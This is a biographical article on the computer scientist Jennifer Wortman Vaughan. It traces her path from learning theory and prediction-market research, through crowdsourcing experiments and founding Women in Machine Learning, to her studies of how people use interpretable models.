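# Jennifer Wortman Vaughan: a career from learning theory to responsible AI

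## Training in learning theory, up to the Penn doctorate of 2009

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who goes by Jenn, is an American computer scientist and a Senior Principal Research Manager at Microsoft Research in New York City. She studies how people understand, use and rely on AI systems. She trained in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs which find patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. She specialised in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data, how much data it needs and what guarantees come with the result. She also worked in algorithmic economics, which uses computer science to study markets, auctions and incentives. Most of her work is now in responsible AI, which covers research and company practice meant to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. In *Bio*, the short biography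 on her website, Vaughan traces her "intellectual roots" to learning theory and algorithmic economics and adds that she now often borrows methods from human-computer interaction and the social sciences.

According to her online CV (Vaughan, 2024), Vaughan took a BA in computer science at Boston University in 2002, with a minor in philosophy and a full-tuition merit scholarship. She then went to Stanford, where she worked as a research assistant from March 2003 and finished a master's degree, specialising in AI, in 2004. Her first conference paper came out of Yoav Shoham's group there. She wrote it with Shoham, Eugene Nudelman and Kevin Leyton-Brown about GAMUT, a generator of games for testing game-theoretic algorithms. (A game here is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do.) This paper and nearly everything else on her publication list up to early 2009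 appear under the name Jennifer Wortman.

She then went to the University of Pennsylvania, where she earned a master's degree in 2006 and a doctorate in August 2009, advised by the learning theorist Michael Kearns. She met Kearns at a visiting weekend for prospective students. The same day she met Hanna Wallach, a Cambridge doctoral student spending a year at Penn, whom the faculty had told to work hard on recruiting her. Both women now work at Microsoft Research and told the story in a podcast it released (Microsoft Research, 2025). In the summer of 2007 she interned at Yahoo! Research in New York with John Langford and David Pennock, and she co-authored papers on wagering with them the next year. She spent the summer of 2008 in Google's research group in New York.

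She recalled in the podcast that she was already interested in people and computer systems, but the people in her models were mathematical ideals with well-defined preferences and beliefs. That was part of the appeal, because a theorist could write down a model with all its assumptions and the rest would follow, with "none of the mess of the real world."

### Learning in one place and working in another

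The mathematics did address one practical complication. Standard learning theory assumes that a program's training examples come from the same distribution as the cases it is later used on, but often they don't. Suppose a company has trained a spam filter on its existing users' mail and a new user signs up. The filter should help, because people mostly agree on what spam is, but the new user gets a different mix of mail. The problem is to work out how badly the filter can do on that mail.

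Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an answer, with Vaughan as the last of six authors. (The printed journal issue is from 2010.) A domain, in their terms, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. The old users' mail is the source domain and the new user's mail is the target. The error of a classifier on a domain is the probability that it disagrees with the correct label there. Their bound then has three parts:

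target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the easy part, since the company has plenty of labelled mail from its old users.

The divergence measures how far apart the two domains are. Ben-David and colleagues define it using only the classifiers under consideration. For each pair of classifiers, they compare how often the two disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target, and the divergence is twice the largest gap. If some pair of spam filters disagrees on 3% of the old mail and 13% of the new mail, and no other pair shows a wider gap, the divergence is 0.20. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so unlabelled mail from both sides is enough for an estimate. A natural alternative is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that accurately from a finite sample when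 the distributions are arbitrary. It is also too strict, because it counts differences that could never affect the classifiers under consideration.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint classifier's errors on the two domains, where the best joint classifier is the one in the class that minimizes this sum. If λ is large, no single classifier in the class does well on both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

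Suppose a filter errs on 5% of the old users' mail, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best joint filter errs on 1% of the old mail and 2% of the new, so λ is 0.03. The filter's error on the new user's mail is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18.

The proof is short, and the same numbers illustrate it. On the old mail, the company's filter is wrong 5% of the time and the best joint filter 1%, so the two disagree on at most 6% of it. Moving to the new mail can raise that disagreement by at most half the divergence, to 16%. The best joint filter is wrong on 2% of the new mail, so the company's filter is wrong on at most 18%. In practice, the divergence is always estimated from samples, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

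To measure λ, the company would need labelled mail from the new user, and with enough of that it would have no reason to adapt the old filter. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests on Amazon product reviews, they treat λ as negligible, on the grounds that one good classifier of positive and negative wording probably exists for all products. That assumption is plausible for reviews, but no one can tell from the bound alone when it fails.

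They also asked what to do once the new user has marked a few messages as spam. The learner can minimise a weighted mix of its errors on the two sets of labelled data, and the theory shows how to choose the weights. When the target sample is small, the learner should use both sets, unless the source sample is also too small to be worth using. Past a certain number of target examples, it should discard the source data, however much there is, because more source data can't remove the bias caused by the difference between the domains. With values close to those in the review tests, that threshold is about 3,130 labelled target examples.

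The tests used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. More distant sources gave higher error, and the mixing weights that minimised the bound also gave low measured error. The bounds were useless as estimates of the error rate, since the distance term alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, but their curves were similar in shape to the measured ones.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had addressed the source-only question in 2006, without Vaughan, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. She joined for the 2007 paper, in which Blitzer, Koby Crammer and colleagues, all then at Penn, gave bounds for mixing source and target data. The journal article combines and extends the two papers. Since 2005 she had also been working with Kearns and Crammer on the related problem of learning from several sources of data when some are less reliable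 or less relevant than others.

### Regret to the best and regret to the average

Her first award-winning paper concerns online learning, where an algorithm makes a decision at every step and learns as it goes. In the classic version there are several "experts", which may be people, forecasting rules or stocks. At each step the algorithm divides its weight among the experts, each expert earns a gain between 0 and 1, and the algorithm earns the weighted average of those gains. Regret is how much less the algorithm has earned by the end than a fixed benchmark, usually the best single expert in hindsight. Standard algorithms keep regret to that expert to roughly the square root of the number of steps, T, whatever the experts do.

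*Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, by Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, added an easier benchmark in 2007, the average of all the experts. An algorithm can match the average exactly by weighting the experts equally and never changing the weights. Yet the standard algorithms can fall well short of it. Suppose one expert earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1. Over T steps each earns T/2, so the best, the worst and the average are all the same. A standard algorithm shifts a little weight to the first expert after it succeeds, just before it fails, and repeats the mistake on every cycle. These losses add up to about √T.

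They proved that this holds more generally. For a wide class of algorithms, including the most familiar ones, the product of the two regrets must be at least on the order of T. Over 10,000 steps, leaving constants aside, such an algorithm with a regret of 100 to the best expert has a regret of about 100 to the average in the worst case. If its regret to the average is reduced to 1, its regret to the best expert can rise to 10,000, which would mean it had learned nothing.

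They got around this with a method they named Phased Aggression. It begins with nearly all its weight on the plain average and a little on a standard learning algorithm. It restarts the learner with twice the weight only when the best expert has pulled clearly ahead of the average, and it repeats this each time a clear lead appears. In the first four phases the method can fall behind the average by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, but each phase it completes leaves it ahead by at least as much as it could have lost. By the fourth phase it has gained at least 7 units and can lose at most 8, for a net loss of at most 1, and the same limit holds in every later phase. Regret to the average therefore stays constant however long the sequence runs. Regret to the best expert can exceed the standard guarantee by a logarithmic factor. They also proved that some such increase is unavoidable, because any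 algorithm whose regret to the best expert stays on the order of √T must, in the worst case, have regret of that order to the average as well.

### Voting experiments on 36 students

Vaughan's other main project at Penn was experimental, with undergraduates as subjects. Since 2005, Kearns's group had been running experiments on how people solve problems together when each sees only a small part of a network. Vaughan helped design, run and analyse the experiment reported in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, which Kearns, Judd and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2009. It was one of her early human-subject experiments, controlled studies in which researchers assign people to conditions and measure what they do.

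Thirty-six students from a course on network science sat at partitioned workstations for several hours and played 81 rounds of at most one minute each. Each student controlled one point in a network of 36 and could switch it between red and blue as often as they liked, but saw only the current choices of their immediate neighbours. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed before the minute was up, and the payoffs favoured different colours for different students. One might get $1.25 for a blue consensus and $0.75 for red, another $0.50 for blue and $1.50 for red. The software shuffled positions every round and scrambled the colours, so that one player's red could be another's blue. This stopped the group from settling on one colour for the whole session.

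The students reached consensus in 55 of the 81 rounds, in 44 seconds on average. In 27 rounds the experimenters gave a minority of 6, 9 or 14 players the most connections and a preference opposed to everyone else's. The group agreed in 24 of these, always on the minority's colour. Typically the majority rushed to its own favourite at first and then switched. In the other 54 rounds the players were split into two equal camps with opposing preferences, and only 31 rounds ended in agreement. Agreement was more common when there were more links between the camps than within them, with 14 of 18 such rounds succeeding, against 17 of 36 with fewer cross-links. Kearns and colleagues suggest that players who could see opposition around them tried their less favoured colour sooner.

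Agreement also depended on how strongly each side felt. It was most common (22 of 27 rounds) when one side cared a lot and the other only mildly, and the side that cared more usually got its way. Agreement was least common (14 of 27) when both sides cared a lot. Stubborn individuals tended to earn more.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to real politics. All 81 rounds took place in one sitting with one group of students, who had hours to get used to each other's habits, and few real votes require unanimity. Kearns and colleagues expected most of the findings to hold under a weaker rule but left that for later work. The result about well-connected minorities is the firmest, since it held in all 24 cases.

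### The dissertation and its honours

Vaughan's dissertation, *Learning from Collective Preferences, Behavior, and Beliefs*, concerned what an algorithm can reliably learn from these three things that large groups of people reveal about themselves. Behaviour and beliefs correspond closely to papers she wrote at the time. Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Collective Behavior*, were inspired by sociology and large internet experiments to study how to learn a model of a population from observations of it. They defined formal models of efficient learning for that setting and gave algorithms for them. Her work on beliefs included two papers she co-wrote in 2008 about prediction markets and wagering, which led into her next period. Preferences are harder to match to a single paper, since both the voting experiments and the work on learning from several differing sources would fit. She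 gave talks under the dissertation's title at ten universities and laboratories between January and May 2009.

Penn made her co-winner of its Rubinoff Award for 2009, which goes to a dissertation that has led or could lead to innovative applications of computer technology. By then she had student paper awards from three conferences:

- COLT 2007, the main conference on learning theory, for the regret paper.
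- COLT 2008, for *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, with Maria-Florina Balcan and Steve Hanneke. In active learning the algorithm chooses which examples it wants labelled, and the paper concerns how many labels that takes.
- UAI 2009, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, for *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, with Kearns, Kuzman Ganchev and Yuriy Nevmyvaka. Dark pools are stock exchanges that hide the orders waiting on them, so a trader whose order goes through in full never finds out how much more the pool could have taken.

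One of the 2008 papers, on wagering, also won an outstanding paper award at the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce.

### Women in Machine Learning

She was the only woman in her entering class of 20 computer science doctoral students at Penn. She and Wallach coped with the help of a weekly brunch for the women in the department, and from 2005 to 2008 she organised a group there for female students and faculty. The larger project began at the end of 2005 at NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, which then drew about 900 people. The founders gave the account that follows on the Microsoft Research podcast, relying on memories twenty years old.

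Wallach was sharing a hotel room with other women at the conference for the first time. Five of them, all doctoral students, sat in the room listing every other woman in machine learning they could think of. They got to about ten and were impressed that there were so many. Back in Philadelphia, Wallach and Vaughan made a plan over lunch. With a third student, Lisa Wainer, they proposed a session of short research talks to the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. By the time they submitted the proposal, they had about 25 names.

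The conference turned them down, so the three held their own event the day before Grace Hopper 2006, with Penn paying for much of it. Around 100 women came to a full day of talks and posters. Vaughan remembered the poster session as more supportive than any other she had attended, and said the day had focused on research, as intended. Wallach doubted the event would be repeated.

Not everybody thought the workshop was needed. Wallach recalled that a male researcher said at dinner that women's experience of the field was no different from men's. About an hour later, he described how out of place he and a friend had felt in the bar of an all-women's college, and Wallach pointed out that he had just made the case for the workshop.

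Money was a more lasting problem because Penn could not keep paying for the workshop. The organisers worked with the computer scientist Amy Greenwald to get a grant from the National Science Foundation, and they also raised donations. After two years they moved the workshop from Grace Hopper to the day before NeurIPS. Travel money for the workshop then helped women attend the main conference as well, where they could find familiar faces for the rest of the week.

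A board, with Wallach as its first president, took over long-term concerns from each year's organisers, and the organisation later became a registered non-profit. Vaughan sat on the board for most of the years from 2009 to 2018 and has since served as a senior advisor. Similar groups followed, including Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Queer in AI. Timnit Gebru co-founded Black in AI while she was a postdoctoral researcher in the same Microsoft laboratory as Vaughan and Wallach.

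The organisers of the 20th workshop, set for 2 December 2025 in San Diego, received more than 400 submissions and accepted 250. WiML also runs a worldwide mentoring programme for women and nonbinary people, with about 50 new mentors a year. Wallach is no longer much involved in running WiML and is glad it doesn't need her. Vaughan counts founding the workshop among her proudest career achievements, perhaps the proudest. She had given opening remarks at several earlier workshops, and in 2025 she was scheduled to give a keynote on AI and critical thinking, the first time in twenty years that she would speak there about her own research.

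## Prediction markets and crowdsourcing at Harvard, UCLA and Microsoft, 2009 to 2016

In September 2009, a month after receiving her doctorate, Vaughan began a one-year postdoctoral position at Harvard as a Computing Innovation Fellow, funded by the National Science Foundation. Her mentors were Yiling Chen, who works on prediction markets, and the theorist Leslie Valiant. Chen became one of her most frequent co-authors.

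Vaughan joined UCLA as an assistant professor of computer science in September 2010. She designed a graduate course on machine learning theory and took on a doctoral student, Chien-Ju Ho. In 2011 she received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, and UCLA's Symantec Term Chair in Computer Science. In 2012 she received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers.

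She left UCLA in September 2012, after two years, and said on the Microsoft Research podcast that overall the job "just wasn't a great fit." Her department was mostly men, but perhaps more important, she had no network there. She was lonely and more stressed than at any other time she could remember, though she was grateful for the support of Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor in another UCLA department.

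Microsoft had also just opened a laboratory in New York that focused on machine learning, algorithmic economics and computational social science. Her research covered all three. The laboratory's economists were already building prediction markets based on her theory, and she knew John Langford and David Pennock from her Yahoo! internship. She thinks she tried to apply before the laboratory had officially opened. When she started in October 2012, the laboratory was "13 men and me." She remained an adjunct professor at UCLA until June 2016 and supervised Ho until he finished in 2015.

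### How an automated market maker works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance should buy at any price below 70 cents and sell at any price above it, so the market price can serve as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. In a small market, a trader may find nobody to take the other side of a trade, which discourages other traders too. The economist Robin Hanson proposed solving this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts trades at it. His best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

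The program keeps count of the contracts it has sold on each outcome, q₁, q₂ and so on, and computes a cost function:

C(q) = b log Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

The logarithm is the natural one, and b is a constant that the organiser chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of C:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

These prices are always positive and always add up to 1, as probabilities must.

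In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no contracts sold, both prices are 0.50. A trader who buys 50 Yes contracts raises C from 69.315 to 97.408 and pays the difference, $28.09, or about 56 cents per contract. The price of Yes rises to about 0.62. If the answer turns out to be yes, she collects $50, a profit of $21.91.

If a second trader disagrees and buys 50 No contracts, he pays $21.91 and both prices return to 0.50. The program has then taken in $50 and owes $50 whatever the outcome, so it loses nothing. It loses money when traders move the price in the right direction and nobody moves it back, and this loss is in effect what the organiser pays for the forecast. Even if traders push the price of the correct answer almost to 1, the loss stays below 100 × log 2, or about $69.31. With N outcomes the limit is b log N. A larger b makes each trade move prices less, but it also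 raises the organiser's maximum loss.

An organiser who doesn't want to risk any money can use a wagering mechanism. Each participant states a probability and stakes some money, and the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to how accurate the forecasts were. Vaughan studied these mechanisms in her award-winning 2008 paper, *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, with Nicolas Lambert, Langford, Chen, Pennock and two others. She kept working on them at Microsoft, often with Pennock.

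### Market prices as learning weights

During Vaughan's year at Harvard, *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) connected market makers to the experts problem from her doctoral work, in which an algorithm divides its weight among experts to keep its regret low. The paper measures losses between 0 and 1 instead of gains, and treats each outcome in a market as an expert. When an expert has a loss, the algorithm simulates a trader selling contracts on that outcome in proportion to the loss. This lowers the outcome's price, and the algorithm uses the new prices as its weights for the next step.

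With Hanson's cost function, the weights that come out are those of Weighted Majority, a standard algorithm for the experts problem:

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σ exp(−ηLⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. With two experts and η = 0.01, an expert whose total loss is 50 lower than the other's has a weight of 0.62. This equals the price of Yes after the 50-contract purchase above because the arithmetic is the same.

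The limit on the market maker's loss then gives a limit on regret. Call the first limit B, and let ε be the number of contracts sold per unit of expert loss. In the pretend market, the market maker's loss equals ε times the algorithm's regret, apart from a small error at each step because the price moves while the trade is going through. If φ bounds how fast prices can change, then over T steps

ε × regret ≤ B + ε²φT/2

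With the best choice of ε, regret is at most √(2BφT). For the LMSR, B is b log N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T log N). With two experts and 10,000 steps, regret is at most 167, or less than 0.02 per step.

Other researchers, including Chen, had already derived the LMSR's loss limit from the regret bound. Chen and Vaughan proved the converse for a much wider class of markets, deriving regret bounds from loss limits. They also showed that markets with convex cost functions correspond exactly to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader. An algorithm that puts all its weight on the expert with the best record can be wrong at every step if two experts take turns losing. Follow the Regularized Leader algorithms add a penalty that limits sudden changes in the weights, and choosing a market's cost function amounts to choosing that penalty.

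Chen and Vaughan suggested that the link between prediction markets and no-regret learning helps explain why the markets are so accurate. It can be at most part of the explanation, because the regret bound holds for any sequence of trades, including foolish ones, whether or not the traders have useful information. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) credits Chen and Vaughan with first showing that these market makers do no-regret learning, but notes that they did not model the traders directly. Vaughan studied the traders with Rajiv Sethi, using simulations to see whether prices settle at a value that combines the traders' beliefs.

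### Markets with too many outcomes

The LMSR has to add up a term for every possible outcome. A race between ten horses has 3,628,800 finishing orders, and a US presidential election has 2⁵⁰ outcomes, more than a quadrillion, if each one names a winner in every state. Limiting what people can bet on doesn't necessarily make prices easier to compute. In 2008 Vaughan, Chen, Pennock and two colleagues had shown that pricing bets of the form "horse A beats horse B" with the LMSR is #P-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient method to exist.

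Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, stopped trying to fit contracts to the LMSR. They let the organiser choose the contracts first and then asked what a market maker for those contracts would have to look like. (Jacob Abernethy was then at Berkeley. The main conference version followed in 2011 and the journal article in 2013.) They set five conditions:

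- Splitting a purchase into parts doesn't change its total cost.
- Every contract has a well-defined price at all times.
- Buying a bundle of contracts never lowers its price.
- Nobody can make a guaranteed profit.
- Traders can move prices to match any belief they hold.

They proved that any such market maker must use a convex cost function, and that the prices it can reach must be exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs. They also showed how to build one. The organiser chooses a penalty function over the allowed prices, similar to the one in the learning algorithms, and the program finds current prices by solving an optimisation problem. Computers can do this efficiently if a manageable number of simple constraints describes the allowed prices.

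Their first example was a market on where a falling satellite will land. There are infinitely many possible landing points, but three contracts are enough, one for each coordinate of the point on the globe. The organiser can set the maximum loss in advance. A low limit makes the market shallow, which means small trades move prices a lot. Abernethy and colleagues proved that this can't be avoided, because the worst-case loss has to grow at least in proportion to the market's depth.

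For the horse race they relaxed the fourth condition. In any finishing order, at least one of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" is true, so the three prices ought to add up to at least 1. Their market maker quickly checks every such trio. With up to four horses the checks catch every inconsistency, but in larger fields they can miss some, and a trader who spots one can make a riskless profit. If the initial prices are consistent, this profit costs the market maker nothing extra, because another trader's mistake must have created the inconsistency, and that trader pays for it.

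Later research brought the framework into working markets. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from a June 2015 workshop, reports that Miroslav Dudík and others built on it to run markets where people could trade almost any contract they could define. The PredictWise election market and the Microsoft Prediction Service used that method. Vaughan was one of the white paper's five authors, so this is partly her own assessment, and they said only that the method was "starting to gain traction in industry." Researchers still cite the 2013 article, for example in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026).

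### From traders to paid workers

Vaughan's CAREER project covered learning and incentives in data that online communities generate. Much of her work with Ho was on crowdsourcing, where a requester gives small tasks to many people online, usually for pay. They began with mathematical papers in 2012 and 2013, the second also with Shahin Jabbari, on how to assign tasks to workers. In 2014 Ho, Vaughan and Aleksandrs Slivkins of Microsoft turned to contracts and designed an algorithm that adjusts bonus payments as it learns how workers respond. It relied on the standard principal-agent model from economics, where a worker chooses the effort that maximises expected pay minus the cost of the effort.

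In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested how real workers respond to bonuses. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether paying extra for good work improves it. They ran the experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site where requesters can reject work. A worker whose work is rejected isn't paid for it and gets a lower approval rating, which affects which tasks they can get later.

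In the first experiment, 1,000 workers each looked for spelling errors in an article where the researchers had planted 20. Everyone was offered 50 cents. After accepting the task, a third of the workers were told nothing about a bonus, a third were told they would get an extra $1 however well they did, and a third were told they could earn the extra $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. Half of each group were also promised the basic pay if they found at least one error.

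Without that promise, workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those offered no bonus. So did workers who got the extra dollar regardless, but they cost the requester $1.50 each, compared with $0.97 for those who had to earn it. Among workers offered no bonus, the promise reduced the number of errors found by 1.5. Apparently many workers had been trying harder than necessary because they feared their work would be rejected, and that fear had about as much effect as a $1 bonus.

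Follow-up experiments with the same task varied the bonus. A 5-cent bonus made no difference, which may explain why an earlier study with 3-cent bonuses had found little effect. In another comparison, some workers had to find 5 errors to earn the bonus, while others had to find 25% of the errors found by other workers. The article had 20 errors, so the two targets were nearly the same, but the second group found 1.9 more errors on average. They didn't know how many errors there were and may have aimed high to be safe.

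The researchers then compared four kinds of task, using time spent as a rough measure of effort:

| Task | Workers | More time, better work? | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than every other payment scheme tested |
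| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No significant difference |

Bonuses helped only on tasks where workers who took longer also did better work. On the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. On the speech task they got 75.4% right, so they were probably limited by ability. Ho and colleagues advise requesters to run a small pilot at a fixed rate and check whether slower workers do better before paying bonuses. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a correlation across only four tasks.

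These results don't fit the standard model, where workers know what they will be paid. If the basic pay is certain, raising it adds the same amount whatever effort the worker chooses, so it shouldn't change the effort. Ho and colleagues therefore added the worker's own beliefs:

value to the worker = basic pay × perceived chance of acceptance + bonus × perceived chance of earning it − cost of effort

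In the new model, workers with higher base pay lose more if their work is rejected, so they have a reason to be careful. The cost of effort can also be negative, to allow for people who enjoy the task or take pride in it. Still, the experiments gave more support to the idea that workers respond to money than to rival explanations. In the image task, an unexpected bonus worked no better than the same total pay announced in advance, so gratitude doesn't seem to have affected the results. According to Ho and colleagues, the results of the 2014 contract paper also hold under the new model. The experimental paper was one of 8 nominees for the best paper award at the 2015 World Wide Web Conference, out of 929 submissions.

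### The network among the workers

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, both at Microsoft Research, had already found that crowd workers collaborate, contrary to the other common assumption, that they act independently. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, they and their colleagues used interviews and fieldwork to show that workers help each other with paperwork, pass on well-paid tasks and give each other the company they would get in an office. Nobody knew how common this was.

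In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray, Suri and Vaughan set out to map the whole network of communication among workers on Mechanical Turk. Ming Yin was a Harvard doctoral student and an intern at Microsoft. Amazon had no record of who talked to whom, so the researchers posted a task that paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered some questions and swapped nicknames with any other workers they knew. They could then enter those nicknames to add links to a map of the network, and explore the map. The researchers didn't pay for each link because that would have encouraged workers to invent them.

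In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers took part, probably close to everyone active on the site at the time. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link to another worker, and there were 5,268 links in all. Half of the connected workers had two links or fewer, but one had 321. In the largest group, 994 workers were linked to each other directly or through others. About 90% of links were between people who talked on online forums, which workers had set up outside Amazon's site. Workers outside the United States relied more on private channels such as instant messages and were more likely to talk about everyday life.

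Most workers reported no links, so independence may be a fair assumption for them. But the 13.4% figure is probably too low, because a link appeared only if two people exchanged nicknames. The task may also have prompted new conversations. For researchers, this mainly means that a sample of crowd workers isn't a set of independent draws, because workers tell similar people about a task and may discuss the answers. Yin and colleagues point out that random assignment still makes the groups in an experiment comparable, although the size of an effect may depend on who heard about the study.

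Connected workers found the task sooner and had slightly higher approval ratings, averaging 98.6% against 97.4%. The researchers couldn't tell whether connections helped people succeed or successful people made more connections. It is also unclear from the network how much pay motivates these workers, because forums help them find better-paid tasks but many also seem to value each other's company. A version of the map later appeared in *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and Suri's book about this kind of labour.

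Vaughan summarised research on crowdsourcing for other machine learning researchers in a 2016 NeurIPS tutorial and a 46-page survey, *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2018). The field mostly used crowd workers to label training data, but she described other uses, including checking models for errors and running behavioural experiments. She also drew practical advice from studies of how workers respond to pay and to one another. Her own experiments on interpretability, which began around the same time, also used crowd workers.

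## The turn to responsible AI, 2016 to 2022

Around 2016, Vaughan attended a panel discussion on AI and society in Washington, DC, where a panellist said that AI systems would soon be so good that they would take all the uncertainty out of people's decisions. She thought this claim was irresponsible. Back in New York, she complained about it to Hanna Wallach, who had joined the Microsoft laboratory a year or two after her, and they spent the next couple of months working out why it bothered them so much. Vaughan told the story in *Designing for Intelligibility*, a 2020 podcast episode from Radical AI, and again in the 2025 conversation that Microsoft Research released.

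Vaughan turned to responsible AI partly because of her training as a theorist. Theorists state every assumption, and she worried that people who relied on a model's predictions knew neither its assumptions nor how uncertain it was. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's estimated chance of winning the US presidential election was about 80%, and Vaughan saw people treat the result as settled. She and Wallach began reading new research on interpretability, which is how far people can understand a model's behaviour. Many researchers called a model interpretable without saying to whom or for what purpose, and few tested it with real people.

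Wortman Vaughan had recent experience checking assumptions about people. Around 2014, Siddharth Suri told her that real crowd workers didn't behave as her mathematical model assumed, which led to their experiments on bonuses.

She began working on fairness at about the same time, when colleagues started a reading group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. FATE, her group at Microsoft Research, is named after these four subjects. Fairness appealed to her partly because she had often been one of very few women in the room. Her first papers on it were still theoretical. She was comfortable using mathematical models to show how a system could go wrong, but not to define algorithms as provably fair, because an oversimplified model could do harm.

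The papers on Vaughan's CV suggest that her research changed gradually, although a talk she gave in 2022 and 2023, once as a conference keynote, was subtitled "Why My Research Trajectory Took a Surprising Turn". *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, which she wrote with Miroslav Dudík and four others, appeared at a theory conference in 2017 and in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2020. It is about learning algorithms that use an existing optimisation program instead of searching through every option. She published another paper on regret in 2020, and her work on forecasting competitions appeared in a journal as late as 2023.

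As a doctoral student she had briefly tried applied machine learning and found it "way too messy". By 2020 almost all her research involved collaborators from fields such as human-computer interaction, and she told Radical AI that she no longer knew whether to call herself a theorist. Some people had questioned whether she was still a computer scientist. She said that her early theory papers had won more awards but that the newer work had more impact. In 2019 CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, gave an honourable mention to one of these newer papers, a study with Ming Yin and Wallach of how a model's accuracy affects people's trust in it. CHI recognised two more of her papers in 2020.

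### Testing interpretable models on people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Wortman Vaughan wrote it with Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, who was an intern and later a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, and with Daniel Goldstein, Jake Hofman and Wallach. They presented early results in 2017 and published the final version at CHI in 2021. They thought that nobody can measure interpretability directly, but that a designer can change things that might affect it, such as how many features a model uses, and a researcher can then measure what people do.

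Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For some participants, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight features. Half of each group saw the weights (a "clear" model) and half did not (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight features of each one, and the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

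In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Another group worked without a model.

People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models did better on average than people without one, and would have done even better by copying the model's prediction.

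The experiment used its last two apartments to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, without accounting for how unusual three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom apartment. It therefore priced such an apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. For the less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model made better estimates than people who had it.

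The other three experiments looked for an explanation:

| Experiment | People | Change to the design | Correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Clear model worse than black box |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Clear model worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw a model | No significant difference |
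| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half got a warning about unusual apartments | Clear model worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also used a finer measure of influence called weight of advice, the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure didn't differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either. It also didn't matter whether the researchers said the black box's predictions came from a model or from a human expert.

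Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the missed mistakes. People with a clear model may have been anchored by their own accurate guess of its inflated prediction, or the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, participants did not guess the prediction first, and those with the clear model still did worse, which favours distraction. The warning's success also fits the distraction explanation, although the warning might have helped people who overlooked the bathrooms for any other reason.

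All four experiments used the same simple kind of model, the same task and members of the public, so the results may not hold for doctors or judges. The results also don't mean that companies should hide how models work. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weights, and finding the flaw in a black box would have been harder. They suggested warning people about unusual cases, asking people for their own estimates first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

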